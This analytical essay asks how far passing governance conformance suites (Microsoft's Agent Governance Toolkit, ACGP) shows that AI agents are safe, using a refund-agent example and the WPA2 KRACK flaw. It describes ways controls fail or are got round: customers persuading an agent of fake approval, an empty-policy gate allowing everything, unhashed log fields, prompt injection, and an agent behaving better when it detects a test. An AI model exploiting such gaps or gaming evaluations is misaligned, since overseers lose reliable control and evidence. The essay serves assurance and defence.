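# Conformance to a Governance Specification and the Actual Safety of AI Agents

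## What conformance, certification and safety mean

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending mail, changing a database or paying out money. A governance specification is a document that states what an agent must, should or may do, such as which actions need a human's approval or which events to log. An agent conforms when it meets the specification's requirements. Some specifications now come with a conformance suite, which is a set of tests for deciding whether an implementation conforms. Outside bodies have also begun to issue certificates for agents and the companies that run them.

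Safety is a separate property, meaning freedom from unacceptable harm when people use a system in its real setting. Conformance can support a claim of safety, but a system can have either one without the other. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment, security chips, aircraft and medical implants have decades of experience with how this happens. Engineers use the word assurance for justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. Anyone who buys or regulates an agent needs to know how much assurance a pass gives.

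For example, an online shop might allow its customer-service agent to issue refunds. The agent's specification might contain these lines: the agent MUST NOT refund more than $100 without a human's approval, it SHOULD check the order number before paying, and it MAY offer store credit instead of money.

### From requirement to test

The capital letters follow a convention from RFCs, the documents that define the internet's protocols. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the terms. MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification, and MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition. SHOULD lets an implementer ignore an item for valid reasons, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY marks an item as optional, and a product that includes the option must still work with one that lacks it. So if the order-number check is a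 SHOULD, a refund agent that skips it for a good reason still conforms, and two conforming agents can behave quite differently.

Bradner also told authors to use these words sparingly, only where products need them to work together or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm, and not to force a particular method on implementers. This advice matters when reading a pass rate, because if most of a specification's 200 MUSTs concern field names and file formats, an agent can pass 195 of them and fail the five that protect customers.

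To test a requirement, someone has to turn it into a situation with an observable right answer. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test a sample, and the maker may use any material that passes. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, regardless of how well other pipes would perform. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for better designs.

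The refund limit is a performance requirement. Suppose a payment gate, written in ordinary code, receives each refund request and returns "allow" or "deny". The tester can then write test vectors, which are fixed inputs paired with the exact output a conforming gate must return. The gate must return "allow" for a $100.00 request without approval, "deny" for a $100.01 request without approval, and "allow" for the same $100.01 request with a valid approval.

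The model in front of the gate needs a different kind of test, a behavioural test, which runs the agent and judges its actions. For example, a tester might play a customer who insists that a manager has already agreed to a $400 refund, and see what the agent does. The same message can produce different actions on different runs, so one success is only weak evidence of how the agent will usually act.

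Both kinds of test are better at proving failure than success. NIST's *conformance testing 101* calls the approach falsification testing. One failed test proves that an implementation does not conform, but an implementation that passes every test may still violate the specification in ways the tests did not cover. Testers cannot check every case, because even thirty independent yes-or-no conditions on a refund, such as whether the customer is new or the item is on sale, give more than a billion combinations.

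Within that limit, a conformance suite is still worth having. Without one, each shop writes its own tests or none, and a supplier can choose the demonstration that makes its product look best. A common suite sets a minimum, because a gate that pays out $100.01 without approval fails wherever anyone runs it. It also lets buyers compare suppliers on at least the points it tests. Carnahan and Phelps describe conformance to a known standard as an efficient way to tell buyers about a product's safety and suitability, and NIST says conformance testing raises confidence in quality and makes products more likely to work together. NIST also explains elsewhere that conformity assessment judges a product against the criteria of a standard and is not a way to decide which of two products is better. A suite also finds faults quickly. Three test vectors run in well under a second after every change to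 the code, and they will catch a limit mistyped as $1000 before a customer does.

### Who does the checking, and what the certificate covers

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary and sorts assessments by who carries them out.

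In a first-party assessment, the supplier of the refund agent tests its own product and issues a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the supplier hires a consultant who works under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the product, like the shop, which might test the agent before buying it. ISO/IEC also count regulators who act for consumers as second parties. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user interest. Only a third party can issue a certification, which is a written statement that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements.

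Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration is generally suitable where a non-conforming product poses little risk, or where penalties and recalls can deal with one that reaches the market. The European Commission similarly describes it as an option for products of low risk and complexity. An agent that can suggest refunds to a human clerk might fit that description, but one that can pay them unsupervised, thousands of times a day, fits it less well.

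Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. ISO does not certify anyone, though many companies advertise themselves as "ISO certified". Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and they may do so without accreditation. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. A certification body can meet that definition and still be paid by the company it certifies. The payment is relevant to its impartiality, which is a separate term in the same vocabulary.

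Certificates also differ in what they cover, which causes much confusion. Each has a scope, which is the exact product, version, configuration and conditions to which it applies. A product certificate covers a product that the certifier has tested or inspected, often with later checks on samples from the factory or the market. A design certificate covers a technical design. *Conformity assessment Modules B and C*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, sets out a type examination in which an approved body examines the design and attests that it meets the requirements. The maker remains responsible for building each unit to match the design.

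A management system certificate covers neither, because it concerns how an organisation runs its processes, such as who approves changes, how staff handle complaints and whether managers review the results. The best-known standard of this kind is ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 is its counterpart for AI. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by the International Accreditation Forum and ISO, says that a certified organisation should consistently provide products that meet customers' and legal requirements. But it also says that the requirements in ISO 9001 apply to the management system, and that the certificate does not imply that anyone has certified the product. A shop could therefore hold a management system certificate even if no outsider had ever tested its refund agent.

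### The parts of an agent

It is less obvious what a tester has tested with an agent than with a kettle, because an agent's behaviour comes from all its parts together. The refund agent has a model, usually rented from an AI company, and instructions in which the shop describes the job and the refund policy. It also has tools, such as functions that look up an order, send a message or issue a refund, and permissions that restrict those tools to this account and to amounts up to $100.

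Changing an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions makes it a different system. A newer model may be easier or harder to persuade. An added instruction about keeping customers happy may make the agent more likely to pay in doubtful cases. A new tool for issuing goodwill credits may let it give away money in a way the $100 limit doesn't cover, and a raised permission can turn a small mistake into a large one. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, adds memory, guardrails and untrusted inputs to the list of things that shape behaviour. He tested agents on healthcare and finance tasks, using models of three capability levels, each with two versions of the surrounding context, and found that the context strongly changed how reliable the agent was. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai and used its evaluation software for the study, so he has a stake in the conclusion,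 but it is hard to dispute that context can affect an agent's behaviour.

Good components do not guarantee a safe system either. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which covers vehicles and drones, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly or fails safely. The refund agent has the same weakness. Suppose the gate checks an "approved" field that the model fills in. Every test vector passes because the tester supplies the field directly. In use, a customer who convinces the model that a manager has agreed gets the $400, even though the gate works exactly as specified.

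### Meeting the requirements and having the right ones

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the builders met the requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements were the right ones. (ISO/IEC use both words in another sense, for confirming claims.) A conformance suite does verification, taking the specification as given.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that this leaves out the larger part of the problem. In her account, software causes harm by controlling something. It holds a picture of the state of the world, compares that with its goals and issues a command. Accidents happen most often when the picture is wrong, so the command doesn't suit the actual state. For example, a refund agent with an out-of-date delivery record may refund a customer for a parcel that arrived yesterday, even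 though nothing has broken and every component has met its requirements.

Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so it cannot be established by examining the software alone. Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, describes guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket. When engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the rocket exploded and a satellite was lost. She reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined in 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, conclude that certifiers cannot fix wrong requirements by checking code against them more rigorously.

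That "none" should be read with care, because after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it, and so argue that the requirements were not "complete". Her cases also come largely from fields such as aviation, where developers test code against requirements very thoroughly, so plain coding errors have had many chances to surface before anyone gets hurt. Part of what she observed may therefore be a result of that testing. An agent that a small company put together in a month has not been tested this way, and a conformance suite may well find serious faults in it. She is still right that passing tests, however many, will not reveal a hazard that the requirements miss.

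### Six assumptions between a pass and safety

Suppose the refund agent has passed its suite and the shop displays the certificate. To conclude that the agent is safe, we have to infer that the reported pass was real, that a real pass shows conformance, that an agent that conformed in the laboratory also conforms in the shop today, and that a conforming agent causes no unacceptable harm. These inferences depend on six assumptions. If one fails, the agent may still be safe, but the pass is no longer a good reason to think so.

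The requirements have to be sound, meaning that an agent that meets them all does no unacceptable harm. The shop's $100 limit applies to each refund, so a fraudster who asks for $90 five times in a day gets $450 without the agent breaking any rule. Carnahan and Phelps give a similar example of a coffee-pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element.

The tests have to detect violations. A gate that reads "$1,000" as one dollar because of the comma would still pass all three vectors above, since none of them contains a comma. Likewise, a suite with only polite customers would miss an agent that gives in to threats.

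The tested system has to be the deployed one. If the certifier examined the agent with one model, two tools and a $100 limit, but the shop runs it with a cheaper model and the goodwill-credit tool, the certificate is valid only for the tested version, which customers never use.

Even if the deployed system is identical to the one tested, it may behave differently in use. Test customers write short, clear messages about made-up orders, while real customers send long, angry threads and forward documents that may contain instructions aimed at the agent. The system may also be more careful when it encounters signs of a test, such as order numbers that all begin with "TEST", in which case better test scores would not mean better conduct in use.

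Certification assumes that the assessor is competent and honest. An assessor who has never tried to trick an agent will write weak adversarial tests, and one who copies the supplier's results into the report has not tested the agent. Accreditation supports this assumption but does little for the others, because a competent and honest assessor who works from a poor specification can still certify a poor agent.

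Finally, the result must still be current. The shop may have changed the agent since the test, or circumstances may have changed, for instance if someone has posted wording online that reliably gets a refund. Leveson and Thomas observe that almost all accidents follow a change. The usual remedy is surveillance, which in certification means repeating the assessment at intervals to keep a certificate valid. If the product no longer meets the requirements, the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate. How well surveillance works depends on the interval. If the supplier replaces the model every two months and the certifier returns once a year, five in six versions go into service untested.

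## Two specifications for governing AI agents and what their tests check

In April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), an open-source, general version of the refund agent's payment gate. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action against written rules before the action runs. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes seven packages in five programming languages, with more than 9,500 automated tests. The release is a public preview, so features may still change. AGT is a useful case because Microsoft has published both a conformance suite for it and a long list of things it does not do.

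### The six Baseline requirements

Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, which documents version 1.0 of the rules, starts with a question that buyers and auditors ask suppliers: "can you prove the agent was governed?" Microsoft considers an agent governed if the software intercepted its actions before they ran, checked them against a policy, enforced the decision and kept a record that outsiders can verify, whether or not the actions were good.

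To claim conformance, an implementation must meet six requirements that Microsoft calls Baseline. The engine must intercept every tool call before it runs, with no way to bypass the check (B-1). The same request under the same policy must always get the same decision (B-2), and that decision must be ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP or DEFER (B-3). Microsoft connects STEP_UP and DEFER to human approval, so a request for a $400 refund might return STEP_UP and wait for a manager's approval.

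The engine must also keep a tamper-evident log (B-4). Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents, and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes a $400 refund to $40, the entry no longer matches its hash. If the policy check breaks down, the engine must deny the action, which engineers call failing closed, and log the error (B-5). A policy that inherits from another may not loosen the prohibitions it inherits (B-6). If head office bans refunds to newly added bank accounts, a single branch can't allow them.

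These requirements are sensible for a gate. A customer can sometimes talk a model into almost anything, but a fixed rule returns the same result for a $400 request without approval, whatever the customer says.

### Levels, claims and laws

The Baseline level covers two of AGT's nine specifications. Standard adds four and requires, among other things, that each agent have a cryptographic identity and be unable to pass on more trust than it has. Advanced adds the remaining three, and its requirements include storing the agent's signing key in protected hardware. Microsoft recommends Standard for companies that connect agents to production data, and Advanced for regulated industries and for cases where a regulator or business partner cannot trust the operator.

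Each specification has its own test file. A claimant runs the files for its level, confirms that every test passes, links the results and asks the maintainers to add it to a public list of adopters. The claimant needs a named contact and at least one deployment, which can be a trial. It can keep the results confidential if it lets the maintainers see them under a non-disclosure agreement. For Advanced, the claimant must also supply hardware measurements, a sample log and proof that the signing key never left the hardware. At every level, the claim is a first-party declaration. Microsoft lists four outside organisations on its conformance page: Dayos and Provedit at Standard, and Nobulex and chamber at Baseline.

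Anyone relying on such a claim needs to check in the linked evidence whose code the tests exercised, because the published commands install Microsoft's own Python packages and run the tests that sit beside them. In the list of its own implementations, Microsoft also puts its TypeScript and .NET versions at Standard, which covers six specifications, but it lists tests for only three of them for TypeScript and two for .NET. Neither version has a listed test for the audit specification, which even Baseline requires. Microsoft may have tested the rest elsewhere, but the tests it lists do not support the level it gives.

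A table on the same page matches levels to laws and audit schemes. It pairs Baseline with the EU AI Act's articles on risk management and logging; Standard with the Act's article on human oversight and with HIPAA, the American health privacy law; and Advanced with the strictest tier of American government cloud security. Microsoft labels the table "indicative" and leaves the decision to the customer's lawyers. This caution is right because the human oversight pairing depends on STEP_UP and DEFER decisions reaching a person, while B-3 only limits which values the engine may return. An engine can satisfy B-3 even if nobody reads its STEP_UP decisions.

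The rules set no expiry date for a claim. A claim should record the version of the specification. When version 2.0 is released, version 1.0 claims stay valid for the specifications they covered. An organization could replace its model, tools and policies after making a claim and remain on the list.

### How an engine can pass and restrain nothing

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the most instructive weakness. If a developer adds AGT to an agent but forgets to load any policy files, AGT allows every action by default, and the dashboard still shows "governed". The security firm Periculo identified the risk in a red-team exercise, a deliberate attempt to find ways around the system.

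Suppose the shop makes this mistake, and a customer asks the agent for $400 without approval. The engine meets every Baseline requirement:

| Requirement | What happens with no policies loaded |
|---|---|
| B-1, interception | The engine intercepts the refund request before it runs |
| B-2, consistent decisions | Every request gets the same answer, ALLOW |
| B-3, five permitted decisions | ALLOW is one of them |
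| B-4, tamper-evident log | The log records the ALLOW, and the chain of hashes is intact |
| B-5, deny on error | No error occurs, so the rule never applies |
| B-6, no loosening of prohibitions | There is no prohibition to loosen |

The customer gets the $400. The software treats an empty policy folder as valid, so it raises no error and "deny on error" doesn't apply. The conformance suite can't catch the mistake because it tests the engine, and the shop made its mistake later, in the configuration. A requirement that an engine without policies return DENY would be easy to write and test. Microsoft offers a command that checks which policies are active. For production, it recommends a strict mode that denies any action no rule allows, though this can't help a shop whose only rule allows everything.

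Good rules can fail too, because AGT judges each action separately. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and the engine would allow both steps. The five $90 refunds in one day are another example of allowed actions that add up to harm. A cap on the number of tool calls limits the damage. As of April 2026, Microsoft was working on policies that judge whole sequences of actions, but they were not yet available.

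A similar problem affects identity at the Standard level. Requirement S-1 gives each agent an identifier that begins with "did:mesh", but Microsoft reports that its TypeScript, Rust and Go kits use "did:agentmesh" instead. A policy rule written for one prefix does not match agents with the other, so a rule that bars outside agents from issuing refunds could miss an agent whose identifier came from a different kit.

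AGT also has no model of the physical world. In Microsoft's example, a policy approves moving a warehouse robot to a location where a person is standing. Leveson describes this kind of accident.

### What the log can prove

The log records what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but Microsoft says it does not verify what happened afterwards. If the payment company accepts a refund request and then rejects it an hour later, the log still shows an allowed action. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft of version 1.0, makes the log easier to misread because one of its two record formats has an optional "outcome" field that defaults to "success". Software that never checks the outcome can therefore log actions as successful.

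The same specification leaves several fields out of the hash, including the identity of the person who approved an action and the version of the policy in force. Someone with access to the log could replace one manager's name with another's, and the chain would still verify. Microsoft warns implementers not to rely on these fields to detect tampering, and plans to cover them in version 1.1. Events can also be lost before they reach storage. When the export queue is full (by default, at 1,024 events), the software must discard the oldest event and count the loss. This rule is reasonable because a logging fault could otherwise stop the agent's work, but the hash chain can't be used to detect events that never entered it.

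The documents also list different decisions. The audit specification records allow, deny, escalate or warn, while B-3 permits ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DEFER. Implementers can translate between the lists, but they may do it differently, so an auditor comparing their logs would need to know how each one did it.

### The violation rates of 26.67% and 0.00%

Microsoft's evidence that a gate is worth having comes from an internal test. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, an article of April 2026, concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. The team ran 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, which it had mapped to a list of risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. With safety rules only in the model's instructions, the violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft explains this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios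 succeeding, which fits 12 of 45. (Sixteen of all 60 prompts would give the same percentage.)

The corresponding figure for AGT is 0.00%. The article omits this figure, but maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* reports it from the project's README. According to PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, the figure came from the same scenarios. PolicyLayer, a vendor in the same field, thinks the result should settle whether fixed rules are worth the engineering effort.

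The 26.67% rate supports Microsoft's conclusion that nobody should treat instructions to a model as a security boundary, but the exact rate is uncertain. If 12 of 45 attacks succeeded and the prompts were a random sample of attacks, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 41%. Even 16% would be too high for a payment system. The rate also depends on the model, the instructions and the attacks, so 26.67% is not a general rate for prompts. The article does not name the model or give the number of runs, and refers readers to a benchmark file for the method.

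The 0.00% is weaker evidence. A gate that always applies its rules will block every call they forbid. If a violation means a forbidden call that went through, then zero is almost guaranteed wherever the rules cover the scenario, and Microsoft chose both the rules and the scenarios. The result does show that the code worked on these cases. But an organization that writes its own rules still doesn't know whether they cover the attacks it will face. Even zero failures in 45 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

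A gate that denied every request would also score 0.00%, and only the 15 valid prompts would reveal the problem. The article doesn't report how many of those 15 AGT allowed, so a buyer should ask.

At launch, Microsoft called AGT the first toolkit to address all ten of OWASP's risks for agents. One of these is goal hijacking, where an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. According to its limitations page, AGT does not detect instructions hidden in outside content that corrupt the agent's reasoning, a common method of goal hijacking. Both statements can be true if "address" means that some feature bears on the risk, but a buyer might easily take it to mean more.

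### ACGP: tests with the scores filled in

The Agentic Cognitive Governance Protocol (ACGP) is a much smaller project. MeaningStack develops and maintains the protocol's Python kit, according to its *ACGP*. The specifications are at version 1.0.0-alpha.2, from March 2026. The project's roadmap included a certification programme for the second quarter of 2026. *ACGP* described the TypeScript kit as containing only type definitions, without the code that evaluates actions. There is little public evidence that anyone outside MeaningStack uses the protocol. It still deserves attention because its specifications include test vectors with all their numbers, so anyone can check them by hand.

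ACGP's task is harder than AGT's because it also scores how well the agent reasoned. A program called a steward receives a record of the proposed action, its context and preferably the agent's reasoning. The steward first checks tripwires, which are hard limits such as a ban on trades above $50,000. If no limit is broken, it applies pass-or-fail rules and then collects five scores between 0 and 1, for reasoning quality, knowledge grounding (whether the facts are correct and come from reliable sources), ethical alignment, tool safety and context awareness.

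ACGP's *Blueprints, Traces & Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for combining the scores. The steward multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results to get the CTQ score, and the risk score is 1 minus CTQ. Thresholds then map the risk score to a decision of ok, nudge, escalate or block, and the strictest result from the rules and the scores applies. The thresholds depend on the agent's governance tier, from GT-0 to GT-5. At GT-2, a risk of up to 0.25 is ok, up to 0.40 is a nudge and up to 0.55 is an escalation. At GT-5, the strictest tier, the corresponding limits are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40.

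The five scores may come from simple rules, database lookups or a language model that reads the agent's reasoning. A language model may score the same action differently on different runs, which would make a test hard to repeat. ACGP's *Conformance* (2026) solves this by fixing the scorers' outputs in the test vectors. The implementation receives the five numbers and has to produce the right total and decision, so it doesn't need to run a model.

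The vectors therefore test arithmetic and decision rules, not whether the scores are right. Suppose a customer has convinced the refund agent that a manager agreed to $400, and a model-based scorer rates the agent's reasoning as sound, with a score of 0.90. An implementation that adds up the scores correctly conforms, and the customer gets the money. An implementation whose model-based scorer gave every action 0.95 would also pass, because the suite never runs the scorer.

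One of the tripwire vectors works the same way. It describes an action with an excellent CTQ score of 0.95 and a tripwire for leaked secrets, and the required decision is "halt". But the tripwire is already marked as fired in the input. The vector therefore confirms the important rule that a fired tripwire overrides a good score, but does not test whether the software can recognise a secret.

ACGP tests the decision rules with fixed scores because two stewards that received different scores could disagree without either being at fault. When an implementation uses a model as a scorer, ACGP requires it to record the model, its version, its settings and its raw output, so that others can investigate a strange score. But ACGP has no test of the scorers themselves, and it deliberately leaves out the calibration data that would show whether a score of 0.90 is accurate.

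According to an earlier ACGP draft, conformance would assure users that implementations maintain the protocol's "security and governance guarantees". The project could reasonably promise this for the decision rules, but it now claims less about safety. It has disabled claims under its stricter Safety-Critical profile for this release, and ACGP's *Known Limitations* defers formal verification of safety properties to a future version.

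ACGP's terms are tighter than AGT's in some respects. A claimant must pass every vector in the Standard suite, ACGP's sample report is valid for one year, and a critical fault suspends the claim at once. Small "patch" updates to the specification do not require a new test. Either an outsider or the implementer alone may run the suite.

### When a score is missing

One vector shows how much judgement can hide in correct arithmetic. It concerns a finance agent at GT-2 whose knowledge-grounding scorer is unavailable, so nothing has checked the agent's facts:

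| Dimension | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning quality | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Knowledge grounding | 0.20 | unavailable | none |
| Ethical alignment | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.188 |
| Tool safety | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.182 |
| Context awareness | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.132 |
| Total of available scores | 0.80 | | 0.727 |

The policy in this vector tells the steward to redistribute the missing weight among the other four scores. This amounts to dividing 0.727 by 0.80, which gives 0.90875, or 0.9088 after rounding. The risk is 0.0912, far below the GT-2 limit of 0.25, so the required decision is "ok". (ACGP puts the "ok" in the sample record and not in the list of expected outputs, but the threshold rule permits no other decision.)

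Redistribution in effect gives the missing dimension the weighted average of the others, so the agent gets about 0.91 for facts that nobody checked. If the steward counted the missing score as zero, CTQ would be 0.727 and the risk 0.273, which is a nudge at GT-2. The choice matters more at GT-5. Redistribution would still produce "ok" there, because the risk of 0.0912 is below 0.10, but a zero would escalate the action to a human.

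Redistribution is defensible because a scorer that is down for maintenance is no evidence against the agent, and escalating every action during an outage could overwhelm the human reviewers. ACGP also lets the policy's author choose a fallback score or a complete halt instead, and it requires the public result to show the status "unavailable". If the policy requires sources and the agent fails to provide them, ACGP forbids redistribution and the score of zero counts. The author can therefore write a careful policy, but a steward that carries out a careless one also conforms.

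Even when every scorer works, the weighted sum can let high scores offset a very low one. With the other four scores as they are in the table, a knowledge-grounding score of 0.20 would give a CTQ of 0.767 and a risk of 0.233, and the decision at GT-2 would still be "ok". On ACGP's own scale, anything below 0.3 means "severe quality issues". An agent can therefore compensate for badly wrong facts with orderly reasoning and politeness, unless the policy's author has added a tripwire or a rule to prevent it. This flaw is in the requirement itself, so no test vector that follows the requirement will expose it.

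### A sample with the wrong answer

A conformance suite also depends on the accuracy of its expected results. ACGP's sample vector ctq-001 lists five scores of 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.89, with weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. The weighted sum is 0.886, but the page gives an expected result of 0.8825. The difference of 0.0035 is 35 times the permitted tolerance of 0.0001, so an implementation that follows the formula would fail this test.

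The formula is clearly a plain weighted sum. ACGP uses it in another example and gets the right answer, 0.854, and an ACGP (2026) draft from two months earlier gives the same formula. The most likely explanation is an editing slip. The sum would be exactly 0.8825 if reasoning quality had a weight of 0.30 and tool safety 0.15, both of which the protocol permits, so someone may have changed the weights without updating the answer.

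The slip affects no decision, because risks of 0.114 and 0.1175 fall in the same band at every tier. The suite may also be unaffected, since the printed sample could be only an illustration. The authoritative list of vectors is a manifest file in the project's code repository, and the arithmetic file that ACGP names as an example there is ctq-arithmetic-001. The sample therefore shows an error in the specification's text but doesn't establish that the suite rejects correct implementations.

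Another printed example contains a more serious error, which changes the decision. An agent at GT-2 fails the policy's demand for sources, so its knowledge-grounding score is zero and redistribution is forbidden. The formula gives a score of 0.724 and a risk of 0.276, which leads to a nudge, but the example prints 0.8035 and "ok". In the next example, the tool-safety scorer has crashed with no fallback. The same document requires a score of 0.0 in that case, but the printed score is 0.92. Errors like these are normal in an alpha and easy to fix. Until they are fixed, a developer who copies the examples will build a more lenient steward than one who follows the rules.

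### What a machine can derive and what people must decide

Steven Mih proposes a method that would have caught the arithmetic slip, because it does not allow anyone to write an expected answer by hand. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) describes how to verify records of what agents did. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards. Mih, who works at Action State Group, submitted it as an individual in July 2026. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027.

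Mih is concerned with parties who do not trust each other. Suppose the shop and its payment company disagree about a $400 refund. One signed record shows who had permission and another shows what the agent did, but the records come from different companies and use different formats. Mih wants a third party with no stake in the dispute to be able to check them. Two conforming verifiers given identical inputs must therefore produce identical results, and no AI model may take part in the judging.

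A machine can check whether one record refers to another by recomputing a fingerprint and seeing whether it matches. It can also derive the overall verdict once someone has specified which records the case requires and how their individual verdicts combine. But it cannot derive whether the person named in a credential is the one who acted, or whether one company's "conditional" means what another calls "authorized". People have to settle such questions and write the answers as explicit rules, which a machine can then apply.

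AGT and ACGP both involve some steps that a machine can compute and others that someone has to judge. A machine can determine that $400 exceeds $100, that a hash matches and that 0.0912 is below 0.25. Someone has to judge whether $100 is the right limit, whether reading a customer list and then posting a message is a leak, and whether an action deserves 0.94 for ethical alignment. Both suites test the computed steps almost entirely, and tests are most reliable there. The danger is that when a judgement is recorded as a number or a field, such as the refund gate's "approved", every later step looks like calculation.

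Mih also sets rules for the test vectors. A suite needs cases that a verifier must refuse, because a suite without them would pass a verifier that never refuses anything. Each of these checks needs its own probe, which removes the condition under test and confirms that the result becomes a failure. For AGT, a probe could delete the deny-on-error rule from the engine and confirm that the B-5 test then fails. Expected answers must come from running the rules, which would have given ctq-001 an expected answer of 0.886 from the start.

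Mih reports that such comparisons find problems. In one run, two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of a shared set of vectors, partly because of a condition that neither side had stated. The draft is far from complete, since it leaves the procedure for generating vectors and the format for describing a case to later versions. It also covers only the records. If the shop's policy allowed a refund to a fraudster, a correct verifier will still confirm that the agent had permission, that it paid, and that the records agree.

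## Protocol standards: the WPA2 Wi-Fi flaw and the Model Context Protocol

AGT and ACGP are too new to show how conforming products hold up over years of use, but Wi-Fi has a much longer record. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry body, certifies that devices from different makers follow the same standards and work together. Most of these devices long relied on WPA2, the part of the Wi-Fi standard that encrypts traffic between a device and an access point, such as a home router. For over a decade, the only known way to attack the core of WPA2 was to guess the password. Then *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed that an attacker within radio range could read encrypted traffic without the password. Mathy Vanhoef did this research at KU Leuven in Belgium with his supervisor and co-author, Frank Piessens.

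### Four messages and a counter

WPA2 has two separate mechanisms, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). A handshake sets up a fresh key, and an encryption layer then uses that key to protect the data. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe the four messages of the handshake:

1. The access point sends the device a random number.
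2. The device picks its own random number, combines both numbers with a secret that the two sides already share (such as the network password) to compute a session key, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same session key and sends a second key, for broadcasts. The device then installs both keys, which means that it can start encrypting with them.
4. The device confirms, and the access point installs the session key too.

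For every packet, the encryption layer uses the session key and a packet counter to generate a string of bits called a keystream, then combines it with the message using the XOR operation (⊕). The counter starts at 0 when the device installs the key, goes up by one with each packet, and must never repeat under the same key. If messages P₁ and P₂ share the keystream K, the encrypted packets are C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K. Combining them cancels out the keystream, giving C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, so anyone who knows P₁ can work out P₂. Much internet traffic is predictable enough to make this a real danger.

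Radio messages often get lost, so an access point that doesn't receive message 4 sends message 3 again. By then, the device may already have installed the session key and encrypted some packets. The standard allowed the device to install the same key again, which reset the counter to 0, so the next packets reused the old keystreams. An attacker could cause this by blocking message 4, but background noise could also cause it without one.

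### When following the standard was the problem

A maker could implement WPA2 correctly and still sell a vulnerable product, because the standard allowed the second installation of the key. Vanhoef found that Android, Linux, Apple, Windows and OpenBSD systems were all open to some variant of the attack. The standard required devices to accept a repeated message 3. Windows and iOS 10 violated this requirement by ignoring the repeated message, so they escaped the most serious variant and were safer on this point than systems that conformed.

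Linux and newer Android devices were the worst affected. A remark in the standard suggested that devices clear the session key from memory after installing it. When message 3 arrived again, the software reinstalled the key from the cleared memory, which now held only zeros. About half of all Android devices had this fault. Some users of the Linux software had already noticed the all-zero key, but they treated it as a harmless bug because they didn't realise that an attacker could trigger it.

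Vanhoef found the flaw by rereading OpenBSD's code, not by running a test suite. He was finishing another paper at the time and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Even after his own tests, he did not fully accept that the standard was at fault until he had talked to the vendors and seen how many products had the same weakness.

### What the proofs left out

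In 2005, researchers published proof sketches showing that the handshake keeps the session key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. Both properties still hold under Vanhoef's attack, since the attacker never learns the key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake. The encryption layer had its own proof but, as Vanhoef wrote in his slides, "the combination was not proven secure." The models of the handshake left out the step of installing the key, so they could not represent a device that installed it twice.

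The first repair was also incomplete. The IEEE, the engineering body that maintains the standard, required that devices not reinstall a key already in use. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, got around this by using messages meant for a power-saving mode to make a device install a new broadcast key and then the old one again. The practical impact was low, because the attack worked only on the broadcast key. Still, they concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for a formal model of the standard.

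Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin, an automated prover. It includes key installation and the power-saving mode, and it lets the attacker exploit repeated counter values. Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the known attacks. With certain countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed, Tamarin proves that the session and broadcast keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The result for the unpatched design is a good reason to trust this proof, because a model that couldn't reproduce the known attacks would have "proved" that design safe too.

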